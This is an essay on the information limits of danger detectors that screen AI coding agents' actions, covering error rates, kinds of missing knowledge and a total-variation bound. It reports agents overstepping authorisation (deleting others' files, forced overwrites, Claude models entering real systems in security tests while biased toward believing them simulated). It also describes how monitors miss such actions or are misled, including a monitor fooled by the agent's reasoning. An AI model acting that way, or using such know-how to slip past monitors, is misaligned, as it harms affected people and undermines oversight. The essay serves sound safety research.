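# When a danger detector cannot know enough to separate harmful from harmless actions

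## What a danger detector does and how it goes wrong

A danger detector is a model or rule that classifies an action proposed by an AI system, called the acting system, as harmful or harmless before the system carries it out. Developers use detectors to supervise AI systems that run commands, edit files or send messages with little human attention. Many detectors are language models that take in a request and a proposed command and return a verdict. A detector can err by letting a harmful action through or by stopping a harmless one, and both errors often occur because the detector never received a relevant fact.

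Suppose a developer, Alex, asks a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code for a user) to delete the stale files from a batch of old experiments. The agent searches a shared directory, finds ten files that match, and proposes one command to delete them all. Nine are Alex's, but the tenth belongs to a colleague who still needs it. Before the command runs, it goes to a detector. The detector's view, meaning everything it receives about the action, is Alex's request and the command with its ten file names. Neither includes the name of any file's owner, and Alex did not say whether the agent could delete other people's files.

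If the detector allows the command, the colleague loses the file. If it blocks the command, the nine harmless deletions are delayed while the agent finds another way. The third option is to refer the command to a person, who may recognise the tenth file or may approve without looking. Referring is a form of abstaining, which means giving no verdict and leaving the case to someone else or to a safe default. If all ten files had been Alex's, the request and the command could have been identical, and the right answer would have been to allow it.

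The example is slightly adapted from one that Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, took from a benchmark of software operations tasks. In the original, a user asks an agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the detector approved. When the researchers added the ownership restriction to the request, the detector blocked the same action. Yang and colleagues point out that knowing the owner would not have been enough, because another person's name on a file rules it out only if the user has limited the task to their own files. So the detector needed both information about who owned the files and an authorisation rule, which states which actions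 on which objects the user or owner permits.

These accidents can happen without an attacker or any malice in the acting system. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that receive a harmless request and then delete unrelated files, wipe an old backup of credentials or rewrite configuration that the user never mentioned. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. In an example that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts from that log, a user asks the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, possibly someone else's, and tries to delete it. A harmlessly worded command can also do damage. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user told Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The detector allowed exactly that command, but the tool,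 a compiled program, also replaced the code in a source file with a comment.

### Counting the errors

The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the detector allows. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, whether by blocking or by referring them. Yang and colleagues write these as formulas. Let y be 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, let ŷ be 1 if the detector flags the action and 0 if it allows it, and sum over all actions:

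miss rate = Σ y(1 − ŷ) / Σ y

false-alarm rate = Σ (1 − y)ŷ / Σ (1 − y)

Someone has to set the value of y independently of the detector. In that benchmark, an action counts as authorised only if every object it names is on the permitted list, so Alex's whole command counts as harmful even though nine of its ten deletions are permitted.

Many detectors give each proposed action a danger score and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also raises more false alarms. How much those false alarms matter depends on the base rate, the share of proposed actions that are harmful. The invented counts below assume a base rate of 0.2%, or 20 harmful actions out of 10,000 proposed.

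| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions allowed | 4 | 10 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 16 | 10 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 499 | 90 |
| Harmless actions allowed | 9,481 | 9,890 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.9% |
| Total flags | 515 | 100 |

At the low threshold, the detector flags only 5% of harmless actions, but these outnumber harmful actions by roughly 500 to one. As a result, just 16 of its 515 flags, about 3%, are correct. For a base rate b, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are correct is b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]. When b is tiny, f must also be tiny, or most flags will be false alarms.

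Suppose the detector refers every flag to people who can review 100 cases for every 10,000 actions, which is their review budget. At the low threshold, they receive five times as many flags as they can review, and if they pick 100 at random, they will see about three of the sixteen harmful actions flagged. At the high threshold, they can review every flag and will see all ten harmful actions among them. The high threshold therefore puts more harmful actions in front of a reviewer, even though its miss rate is worse. This is an advantage if unreviewed flagged actions go through by default. If they stay blocked instead, the low threshold also stops the harmful actions nobody reviews, but it holds up about 400 harmless ones.

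Only cases that people examine properly count toward the budget, and that condition is harder to meet than it looks. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they get, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company suspects that many of them click through by reflex.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the detector has to score harmful actions above harmless ones more reliably, which requires the available information to differ between them.

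### Errors that must not happen even once

Error rates are a suitable measure for harms that people can undo, such as the deletion of a file that has a backup. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016, republished 2019), Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), considers a different kind of harm. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

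In Christiano's model, an agent works through a series of episodes, each of which yields a transcript of what the agent observed and did, with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers may consult an oracle that can tell whether any transcript, real or made up, is catastrophic. Once the agent is deployed, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript means the whole effort has failed. With unlimited queries, training is simple in principle. The developers search possible environments for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until they find no more. Christiano is most concerned with the difficulty of this search, which grows exponentially.

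But the oracle also has a difficult job. Christiano suggests that a human can serve as the oracle for weak AI systems. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human, so its oracle would have to be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system in training and can find out what information that system has about its own actions. Alex's agent is far less powerful, but its command already looks inoffensive, and the oracle falls short because it has no record of who owns what.

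Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a problem with the oracle in a comment on Christiano's post. If the oracle judges by outcomes alone and the environment can do anything, then some environment will produce the catastrophe whatever the agent does, and no training can prevent it. One solution is to limit what the environment can do. The other is to have the oracle judge whether the agent's actions were knowably going to cause something bad, but Shah observed that this shrinks the goal from avoiding all catastrophes to avoiding the foreseeable ones. Christiano also leans this way in his post, where he reserves the label for catastrophically bad decisions in situations that the agent could fairly have been expected to handle. I think this concession is larger for a danger detector than it first appears, because "foreseeable" has to mean foreseeable by someone in particular. The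 colleague could have foreseen the loss of the tenth file when neither the agent nor the detector could.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, has set out what a catastrophe detector would have to achieve. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which Mark Xu posted in September 2024, imagines an engineering assistant M that reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A detector C outputs 1 if the action would result in large-scale harm. ARC wants to estimate the probability that C outputs 1 when x comes from some distribution of projects, even when that probability is far too small to find by trying examples. The estimate is useful only if C has two properties:

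- C has a reasonable chance of catching every output of M that people would consider a catastrophe.
- A useful M exists that almost never triggers C.

A detector that allows everything fails the first condition, and one that flags everything fails the second. The "reasonable chance" in the first condition can be small, because ARC expects a system that deliberately seeks to do harm to set off even a weak detector more often than a benign system would. This argument fails if C has no chance of catching some class of catastrophic actions and M knows it. The second condition tolerates many false alarms, as long as the acting system can do its job without triggering them. A detector that blocked every deletion in a shared directory would often be wrong, but an agent could still be useful by listing the stale files and leaving the deletion to Alex.

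ARC's researchers say they do not know how to build a detector with these properties. Their default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine the stronger one's actions, with extra time and tools to compensate. The weaker model might miss a catastrophic action or mistake a harmless one for a catastrophe. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, also warns that a smarter acting system could find ways to fool a detector made of several GPT-5 models working together, however well engineered. ARC still put its effort into estimating the probability, the step it considered more likely to fail. Alex's case gives some reason to doubt that judgement, because the detector there fails even though nobody is trying to fool it.

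The meaning of "catastrophe" is also less settled than the definitions suggest. ARC reserves the word for behaviour that must never occur, such as destroying all life on Earth. It calls a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian undesirable but not catastrophic, while Christiano uses nearly the same case as an example of a catastrophe.

### A detector in daily use

Christiano's oracle and ARC's detector are used during training. ARC assumes that checking every output after training would take too many resources, and adds that blocking an action could itself be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative. Coding agents are an easier setting, because they can usually wait a few seconds before deleting something. Companies now run detectors on live actions.

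In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run, in place of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Permission modes*, the classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions, but not the tools' output. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user takes over the decisions. Auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

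Some of the classifier's default rules apply almost directly to Alex's situation. They block irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and deleting files in shared scratch directories when the files are selected by age or name pattern instead of named individually. These rules substitute for knowing who owns each file. Old files in a shared directory may well include other people's, so the second rule protects the colleague, but it also stops Alex when every file is Alex's own.

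Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little context about the environment. In the company's own test, the classifier let through 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Alex's request is ambiguous, and the context is missing. A more capable model would receive the same request and the same ten file names. It might guess better if, say, the colleague's file follows a different naming pattern, but without such a clue it would have nothing to guess from.

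## Kinds of ignorance in a danger detector

Alex's detector lacked the name of the tenth file's owner and a rule about other people's files. A detector can also lack general knowledge, or fail to do the computation needed to draw a conclusion from what it has. There are also outcomes that nobody can know in advance. The differences matter because fixing one gap often does nothing for another. A tester can identify a detector's gap by keeping the action the same, adding one thing the detector might lack, and checking whether it now reaches the right verdict.

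- A fact about the situation is missing if a true statement about this particular case would settle the verdict. "The tenth file belongs to a colleague" is such a statement, and anyone with access to the directory could check it.
- An authorisation rule is missing if the detector could have every fact of that sort and the right verdict would still depend on what the user or owner permits. Two users might send the same request about the same ten files, one meaning only their own and the other meaning the whole team's.
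- General knowledge is missing if a statement that holds far beyond this case would settle it, such as a manual entry on what a command does or a handbook entry on what happens when two substances mix.
- Computation is missing if the detector already has all it needs and would reach the right verdict with more steps of reasoning. An agent might write a script that assembles a deletion command from fragments, for example, with every fragment in plain sight.
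- The outcome is a matter of chance if nothing that anyone could look up, ask or work out beforehand would settle it. Whether a disk fails halfway through a data transfer is close to this.

Gaps can overlap, as they do in Alex's case, so a tester sometimes has to add two pieces of missing information at once. The tests also distinguish gaps that look alike. In the Claude Code incident where a deployment tool overwrote source code, the detector had no information about what the tool did. If the tool exists only in that project, no manual or training text describes it, so the detector lacked a fact about the project rather than general knowledge.

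*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) applied a test of this form to artificial questions. Each question began with a bit that marked its answer as learnable or random. Putting an answer in the prompt changed the model's predictions for learnable questions but not for random ones, even when the supplied answer was wrong. A changed verdict therefore shows that a detector treats the matter as knowable, but the verdict may be wrong, so someone still has to check it against the truth.

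### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers in machine learning usually divide uncertainty into two types, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates with a coin and a Swahili word. Someone who doesn't know whether a coin will land heads or tails has aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and which more information cannot reduce. Someone who doesn't know whether "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure, but this uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and a dictionary would remove it.

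Chance is aleatoric and the other four gaps are epistemic for a person who can look everything up, but this division fails for a detector with a fixed view. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show why with two classes of objects that overlap when described by a single feature and separate once a second feature is added. Before the addition, the uncertainty in the overlapping region is aleatoric, because more examples can't remove it. Similarly, if harmful and harmless deletions produce identical requests and commands, who owns the files is effectively random to the detector. Adding a column with the owners' names changes the type of uncertainty, even though the files stay the same.

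Engineers had already reached a similar view. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory if not. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, apply the point to chatbots. Some uncertainty is irreducible if the chatbot has only the conversation so far, but the chatbot could reduce it by asking another question.

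Claude Code's detector receives no tool outputs, while the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads shortened outputs and can run read-only queries, according to Yang and colleagues. The Codex detector may therefore be able to find out who owns a file with one query when Claude Code's detector cannot. Calling an uncertainty "irreducible" is incomplete without specifying what the detector may read and whom it may ask.

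Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, make this measurable. Let x be the input as the predictor receives it and z the complete input that x only partly describes, such as the question a user had in mind or the whole of a partly hidden image. Let p be the best possible prediction from x, p_z the best prediction once z is known, and q the prediction the model actually makes. If the loss is logarithmic, then

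expected loss = E[H(p_z)] + E[KL(p_z ‖ p)] + KL(p ‖ q)

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, KL measures how far one prediction is from another, and E averages over the possible values of z. The first term is residual aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even with the complete input. The second is specification uncertainty, which a complete input would remove. The last is epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the model improves.

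As an invented example, suppose that half of the users who send a request like Alex's mean only their own files, and that the matching files include someone else's in 40% of cases, independently of what the user meant. The command is then harmful in 20% of cases. A poorly trained detector might estimate 5%. The table gives the average loss in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip.

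| What the detector has | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Request and command, with an estimate of 5% | 0.92 |
| Request and command, with the correct estimate of 20% | 0.72 |
| The same, plus the user's rule | 0.49 |
| The same, plus the owners' names but no rule | 0.40 |
| The same, plus both | 0 |

More training examples of this kind can move the detector from the first row to the second and no further. The rule alone removes 0.24 bits and the owners' names alone remove 0.32, but together they remove all 0.72, because each removes more uncertainty when the detector also has the other. Extra features reduce aleatoric uncertainty on average, but one can still leave the detector less certain in a particular case. If it learns that a file belongs to somebody else, the chance of harm rises from 20% to 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers,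 has a similar example, in which a model gives a property sale almost no chance until it learns that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse, after which the odds may move towards even.

Vashurin and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when the specification term is large. For a danger detector, this term combines two kinds of missing information, which may have to come from different sources. For example, Alex can say whose files may be deleted, but may not know that the tenth file belongs to a colleague.

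It is also hard to tell the type of gap from a model's uncertainty scores. Vashurin and colleagues tested whether their scores could pick out incomplete questions, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a small Gemma model, the specification score reached 0.78 on questions that had been damaged on purpose and 0.66 on naturally ambiguous ones, while the epistemic score reached 0.52 and 0.54. The specification score therefore picks out incomplete questions to some extent, but not well enough to rely on. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments with the older two-way split in which the two estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

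### The vase on the worktop

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on worktops that were always clear. After deployment, it encounters a worktop with a vase on it. Nothing in its training data shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. A detector trained in the same kitchens would have no better basis for judging a movement that knocks the vase over.

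More practice in uncluttered kitchens would not help. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this for a simple case. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to J, but the predictor has to predict labels in a second region, where the label equals J. After a million training examples, the predictor still lacks exactly one bit of information about the label in the second region. A single example from that region supplies it. In the kitchen, J would be whether breaking the vase matters, and the second region would be worktops with vases.

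Young disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. By the field's usual measure, all the uncertainty here is epistemic, yet more data from the same source removes none of it. Young also analyzes a version in which a small share η of the training examples comes from the second region, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/η. If one training kitchen in 10,000 had a vase, a few hundred kitchens would teach the robot almost nothing about vases.

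Plaut gives an example from an experiment in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over gaps and avoids enemies to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. The goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the wall had fitted the training data equally well.

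The vase example represents different gaps among the five, depending on the detector. A detector that has only seen coffee is missing general knowledge, and telling it that people usually mind when their vases break would be enough for it to judge correctly in most kitchens. A large language model already knows this from its training data, but it doesn't know whether this vase is an heirloom or about to be thrown away, or what the owner allows the robot to risk for a cup of coffee. Plaut accepts that adding vases to the training data would fix the example, but argues that no training set can cover every situation, partly because the world keeps changing. For current detectors, this argument looks weak for household objects and much stronger for, say, one company's private naming conventions.

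### The job number

The danger detector in Claude Code's auto mode lacks some information by design. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from it because files and web pages can contain hostile instructions, and withholds the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the detector into a bad decision. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job without giving the job number, and the agent proposes a command with a number in it. The detector can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it, because any lookup would be in the tool outputs.

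The detector is missing a fact about the situation. The fact is unusually easy to get, since it would be in the same session's records, but a more intelligent detector still couldn't recover it from the same input. Auto mode has a second stage that reasons at length about actions the first stage has flagged, but it works from the same input and so lacks the same fact.

Anthropic's detector did worse on the company's test of overeager actions when it was also shown the tool outputs and the agent's messages. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and reduces the influence of the agent's framing on the verdict. A version that saw only the tool calls had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for because it couldn't see the users' messages, which were its only source of authorisation rules.

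### Missing computation and chance

A detector can receive the decisive information in a form it cannot use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. Standard information theory counts such messages as highly informative about the sender's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. A real reader learns almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to V, the set of predictors that the reader is able to use:

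I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss a predictor in V can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. I_V is the amount by which X reduces that loss. Decrypting a message adds no information in the standard sense, but it can raise I_V from about zero to a large value. For a danger detector, V contains the judgements it can compute in the few seconds before a command runs.

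To an observer with limited computing power, the result of a computation it cannot carry out can look random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of strong pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of digits. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the string exactly, but without it, even the best algorithm would need an unrealistic amount of computing power to distinguish the string from coin flips. An observer could therefore make up for its ignorance with either a huge amount of computation or one short fact, the seed. Likewise, a detector that meets an encrypted script would do better to demand the key than to spend more computation on the script.

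Even the randomness of a coin toss, the standard example of chance, depends on what the observer can measure. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance. No detector will have such detailed measurements of a failing disk, so in practice the failure can still be treated as chance.

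### Having the knowledge and failing to use it

The gaps so far concern information the detector lacked or could not work out. Detectors also make mistakes when they have the information they need, and most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined were of this type. The detector detected the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of a project's shared history, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the detector took this as consent to a forced overwrite. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

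The detector had a rule for this case, even though the user never said whether overwriting was allowed. Anthropic had instructed it to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the user's silence was enough to reach the right verdict. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Yang and colleagues saw a related failure in Codex's detector, which approved some actions it had itself rated as poorly authorised, usually after noting that the damage would be small or reversible.

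A model can also fail to use the evidence it has about the facts. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In July the company had said that the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the simulation. After a closer look, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

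Anthropic's method for telling unused knowledge from missing knowledge would work for detectors as well as for acting systems like these. The researchers showed the tool outputs from a Claude Mythos 5 run, one at a time, to separate instances of the same model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. For another model, over a stretch when it was investigating whether the system was real, the figures were 66% and 31%. Both models had the evidence and could recognise it, but gave it too little weight in context.

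Stronger evidence did not reliably fix this. When the researchers edited the record at one point to make the surroundings look more obviously real, Mythos 5 acknowledged 88% of the time, up from 11%, that they might be real, but it still acted outside the exercise about as often as before. It stopped in most cases only when told outright that the system was real. Rules were also unreliable. The original instructions did not state which systems were off limits, so the researchers added a reminder that only named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

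A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue. Its problem was closer to a missing rule, and giving it the rule helped.

A detector can misread a situation in the same way as the system that is acting in it. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. This supports auto mode's policy of withholding the agent's messages from its detector, although that detector would have caught only two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

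### What each remedy can cure

The table compares four common remedies. "More data" means more training examples like those the detector already has, with no new information about each case.

| What is wrong | More data | A larger model | More thinking time | A question to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact about the situation | Better guesses only | Better guesses only | Only if the view contains a clue | Yes, if the user knows |
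| Missing authorisation rule | Learns what users usually want | Better guesses only | No | Yes, if the user has authority |
| Missing general knowledge | Yes, if the examples cover it | Often | Only if the detector can derive it | Sometimes |
| Missing computation | Sometimes | Often | Yes, within limits | Rarely |
| Chance | Better estimates of the odds | No | No | Only whether the risk is acceptable |
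| Knowledge present but unused | Depends on the training | Not reliably | Not reliably | Can make the point explicit |

A larger model helps with general knowledge mainly because it tends to retain more of what it read in training, which doesn't help when the training text never contained the answer. Kirchhof and colleagues likewise argue that developers cannot train away the problem of incomplete requests, because it arises when the user writes the request. A detector can still learn from experience what people usually mean. After seeing many cleanup requests, it may learn that most users want to delete only their own files, and it will then be right about most users.

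Auto mode gives some idea of how reasoning time affects a detector's errors. Its first stage answers without reasoning and blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions. After the second stage reasons about those, only 0.4% of ordinary actions remain blocked. Some of this improvement probably comes from the added reasoning, though the first stage is also instructed to err towards blocking. However, the miss rate on real overeager actions rises from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage cannot lower this rate because it can only release actions that the first stage has blocked.

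Thinking longer also did little to help the models in the security tests. One spent roughly 50,000 tokens (pieces of text, each about a word or less) considering whether its surroundings were real and reached the wrong answer, as it did in 75% of replays. Different training may help more. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, two newer Claude models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

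Asking the user is the most direct way to supply a missing rule, as long as the user has the authority to answer. Alex can limit the task to Alex's own files but can't give permission to delete a colleague's. For missing facts, a record is often a better source than a person, since users may not know the answer either. Kirchhof and colleagues also warn that too many questions drive users away.

Even when the outcome depends on chance, asking someone may help. Plaut suggests that an AI system should refer risky decisions to a supervisor, who may decide to take the risk. The supervisor cannot predict a disk failure any better than the detector can, but may have the authority to accept a 1% chance of losing the data. The detector can then apply that decision as an authorisation rule.

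## Why a detector cannot separate cases that look the same to it

If Alex had owned all ten files, the deletion would have been harmless, but the request and the command could have been identical. A detector that receives just the request and the command cannot block the harmful command more often than the harmless one. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The verdict depends only on the detector's view, its learned parameters and chance.
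2. The parameters and the chance element have nothing to do with whether this particular action is harmful.
3. The harmful action and the harmless one produce the same view.

If all three conditions hold, the detector flags both actions equally often. If it flags the harmful command 30% of the time, it flags the harmless one 30% of the time, so over many such pairs its miss rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 30%. The two rates add up to 100%, as they would for a detector that flagged everything, flagged nothing or flagged actions at random.

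Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a general version of the argument. Mahran sorts all possible inputs into classes whose members a judge cannot tell apart, and shows that anything the judge computes must be the same for every member of a class. The proof takes one line, because a function returns the same output for the same input. It also covers judges that use randomness, since Mahran counts the random seed as part of the input. The result applies to a detector's stated confidence as well as its verdict, so a detector that is unsure about both commands can't be less sure about the harmful one.

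Premise 2 could realistically fail if a company had trained its detector on last week's directory listing. The detector's parameters would then depend on who owned the tenth file, and it might recognise the name. A detector that retains data from earlier sessions could have the same advantage. In both cases, information about the files reached the detector before the request did, so that information must count as part of the view. Running a query also enlarges a detector's view, so the argument applies to everything the detector has received by the time it gives its verdict.

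### An experiment with matched worlds

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built a test in which all three premises hold until a known moment. Each of its 24 task templates has two versions that differ in a single fact, such as a line of policy or the status of a ticket, and a critical action is authorised in only one of them. In one episode, a user asks an agent to deploy an approved software fix, and the agent finds that the only deployment key in the shared store is another employee's personal key.

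Until the agent reads the decisive fact, the two versions produce identical records. The agent starts from the same text with the same random seed, so it takes the same first action. The simulated tools return the same result, so it takes the same second action, and so on. A monitor that reads this record must therefore flag both versions equally often. Reading the agent's internal activations doesn't help, because they depend only on the record and the model's weights, which are the same in both versions.

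Fayyazi and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51 for violations that agents committed before seeing the decisive fact, and between 0.77 and 0.95 for those committed afterwards. The argument doesn't need data, so the low scores are mainly a check on the experiment. Clearly higher scores for the earlier violations would have meant that the two versions differed somewhere by accident.

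### Measuring how far two sets of views differ

Outside such experiments, premise 3 rarely holds exactly. Harmful deletions may name more files on average than harmless ones, or come later in the day. A detector can use any such difference, and the total variation distance (TV) measures how large the difference is. TV is the largest gap, over all sets of views, between the share of harmful actions whose view falls in the set and the share of harmless actions whose view does. It is 0 if every view is equally common among harmful and harmless actions, and 1 if no view arises from both.

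For every detector,

miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − TV

To derive this, let P(v) be the share of harmful actions that produce the view v, Q(v) the share of harmless actions that do, and φ(v) the probability that the detector flags v. Summing over all views,

miss rate = 1 − Σ P(v)φ(v)

false-alarm rate = Σ Q(v)φ(v)

miss rate + false-alarm rate = 1 − Σ φ(v)[P(v) − Q(v)]

The last sum is largest when the detector always flags views that are more common among harmful actions than among harmless ones, and never flags the rest. It then equals the share of harmful actions that produce the flagged views minus the share of harmless actions that do, which is TV. This maximum also applies to detectors that decide partly at random, because φ(v) may take any value from 0 to 1.

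Statisticians have long used this result for choosing between two hypotheses. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derives it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) gives it in the form used here, with equality for the best possible test. The result doesn't include the base rate, which determines how many false alarms a given false-alarm rate produces.

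The earlier example shows how much worse a detector does when it lacks each piece of information. In that example, half of the users meant only their own files, and 40% of the commands included someone else's.

| What the detector has | TV | Smallest possible sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Request and command | 0 | 1 |
| The same, plus the user's rule | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| The same, plus the owners' names but no rule | 0.75 | 0.25 |
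| The same, plus both | 1 | 0 |

With the rule alone, the detector could flag every command from a user who meant only their own files. It would miss no harmful commands, but it would stop 37.5% of harmless ones. With the owners' names alone, it could flag every command that touches someone else's file, and would stop 25% of harmless commands.

Processing a view cannot increase TV. A detector might summarise the command, translate it or write ten pages of reasoning about it, but any rule it applies to the result is also a rule for the original view, because the processing can be counted as part of the rule. Running the detector ten times and taking a vote is also processing, since all ten runs read the same view. A second detector may help if it receives a different view. Mahran proves that adding a monitor lets a group distinguish more inputs only if the new monitor separates some pair of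 inputs that the existing members all confuse.

More observations of the same kind help only if they differ at least slightly between harmful and harmless cases. Suppose a sensor's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is one unit higher for harmful cases. A single reading gives a TV of 0.38, and the mean of four independent readings gives 0.68, so the smallest possible sum of error rates falls from 0.62 to 0.32. If the two curves are identical, TV stays at 0 for any number of readings. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, argues the same for detectors that vary a model's input and observe its responses. If two mechanisms respond identically to every variation the detector can try, neither a larger detector nor more trials will separate them.

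### Forty visible harms and sixty hidden ones

With partial information, Alex's detector could still avoid every miss with a moderate false alarm rate. Often a detector cannot do this. Suppose that 40 of every 100 harmful actions carry a sign that never occurs on harmless ones, such as a command that switches off logging. The views of the other 60 follow exactly the same distribution as those of harmless actions. The sign appears on 40% of harmful actions and 0% of harmless ones, and no other set of views gives a bigger difference. TV is therefore 0.4, and the error rates must add up to at least 0.6.

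| Actions that the detector flags | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with the sign | 60% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Those with the sign, plus half of the rest | 30% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Those with the sign, plus five-sixths of the rest | 10% | 83% | 0.93 |
| All of them | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The first row reaches the bound, and a developer who can accept a 60% miss rate should stop there. Beyond that row, stopping another 10% of harmless work lowers the miss rate by only six points. If the detector stops half of the remaining actions, it doesn't matter which half, because any choice catches hidden harms and harmless actions in equal proportion. If f is the false-alarm rate, the lowest achievable miss rate is 0.6(1 − f), and a more capable model that sees the same information would have the same limit.

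A moderately good average score can hide this pattern. The best detector here has an AUROC of 0.7 because it ranks harmful actions with the sign above every harmless one and ranks the other harmful actions at chance. A detector that is slightly informative about every harmful action could also score 0.7. In this case, a developer who saw only the score might mistakenly hope that a lower threshold would catch most of the other harmful actions without too many false alarms.

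The bound also implies that if a detector's error rates add up to 0.6, the TV between the views must be at least 0.4. A sum near 1 could mean either that the views are uninformative or that the detector isn't using them well. Yang and colleagues tested three deployed detectors, and their sums ranged from 0.91 to 1.11, about what guessing would give. But the best model setting in their separate common procedure reached 0.59 without reading tool outputs, so the requests and commands held at least some usable information.

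### Success without any understanding of harm

A danger detector might succeed without any concept of harm, just as a smoke alarm detects fires without any concept of fire. Suppose Alex's colleague starts every file name with her initials. A detector trained on past accidents could learn to flag deletions that mix files with different prefixes, even if nothing in it represents ownership. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that a detector's knowledge limits which cases it can separate.

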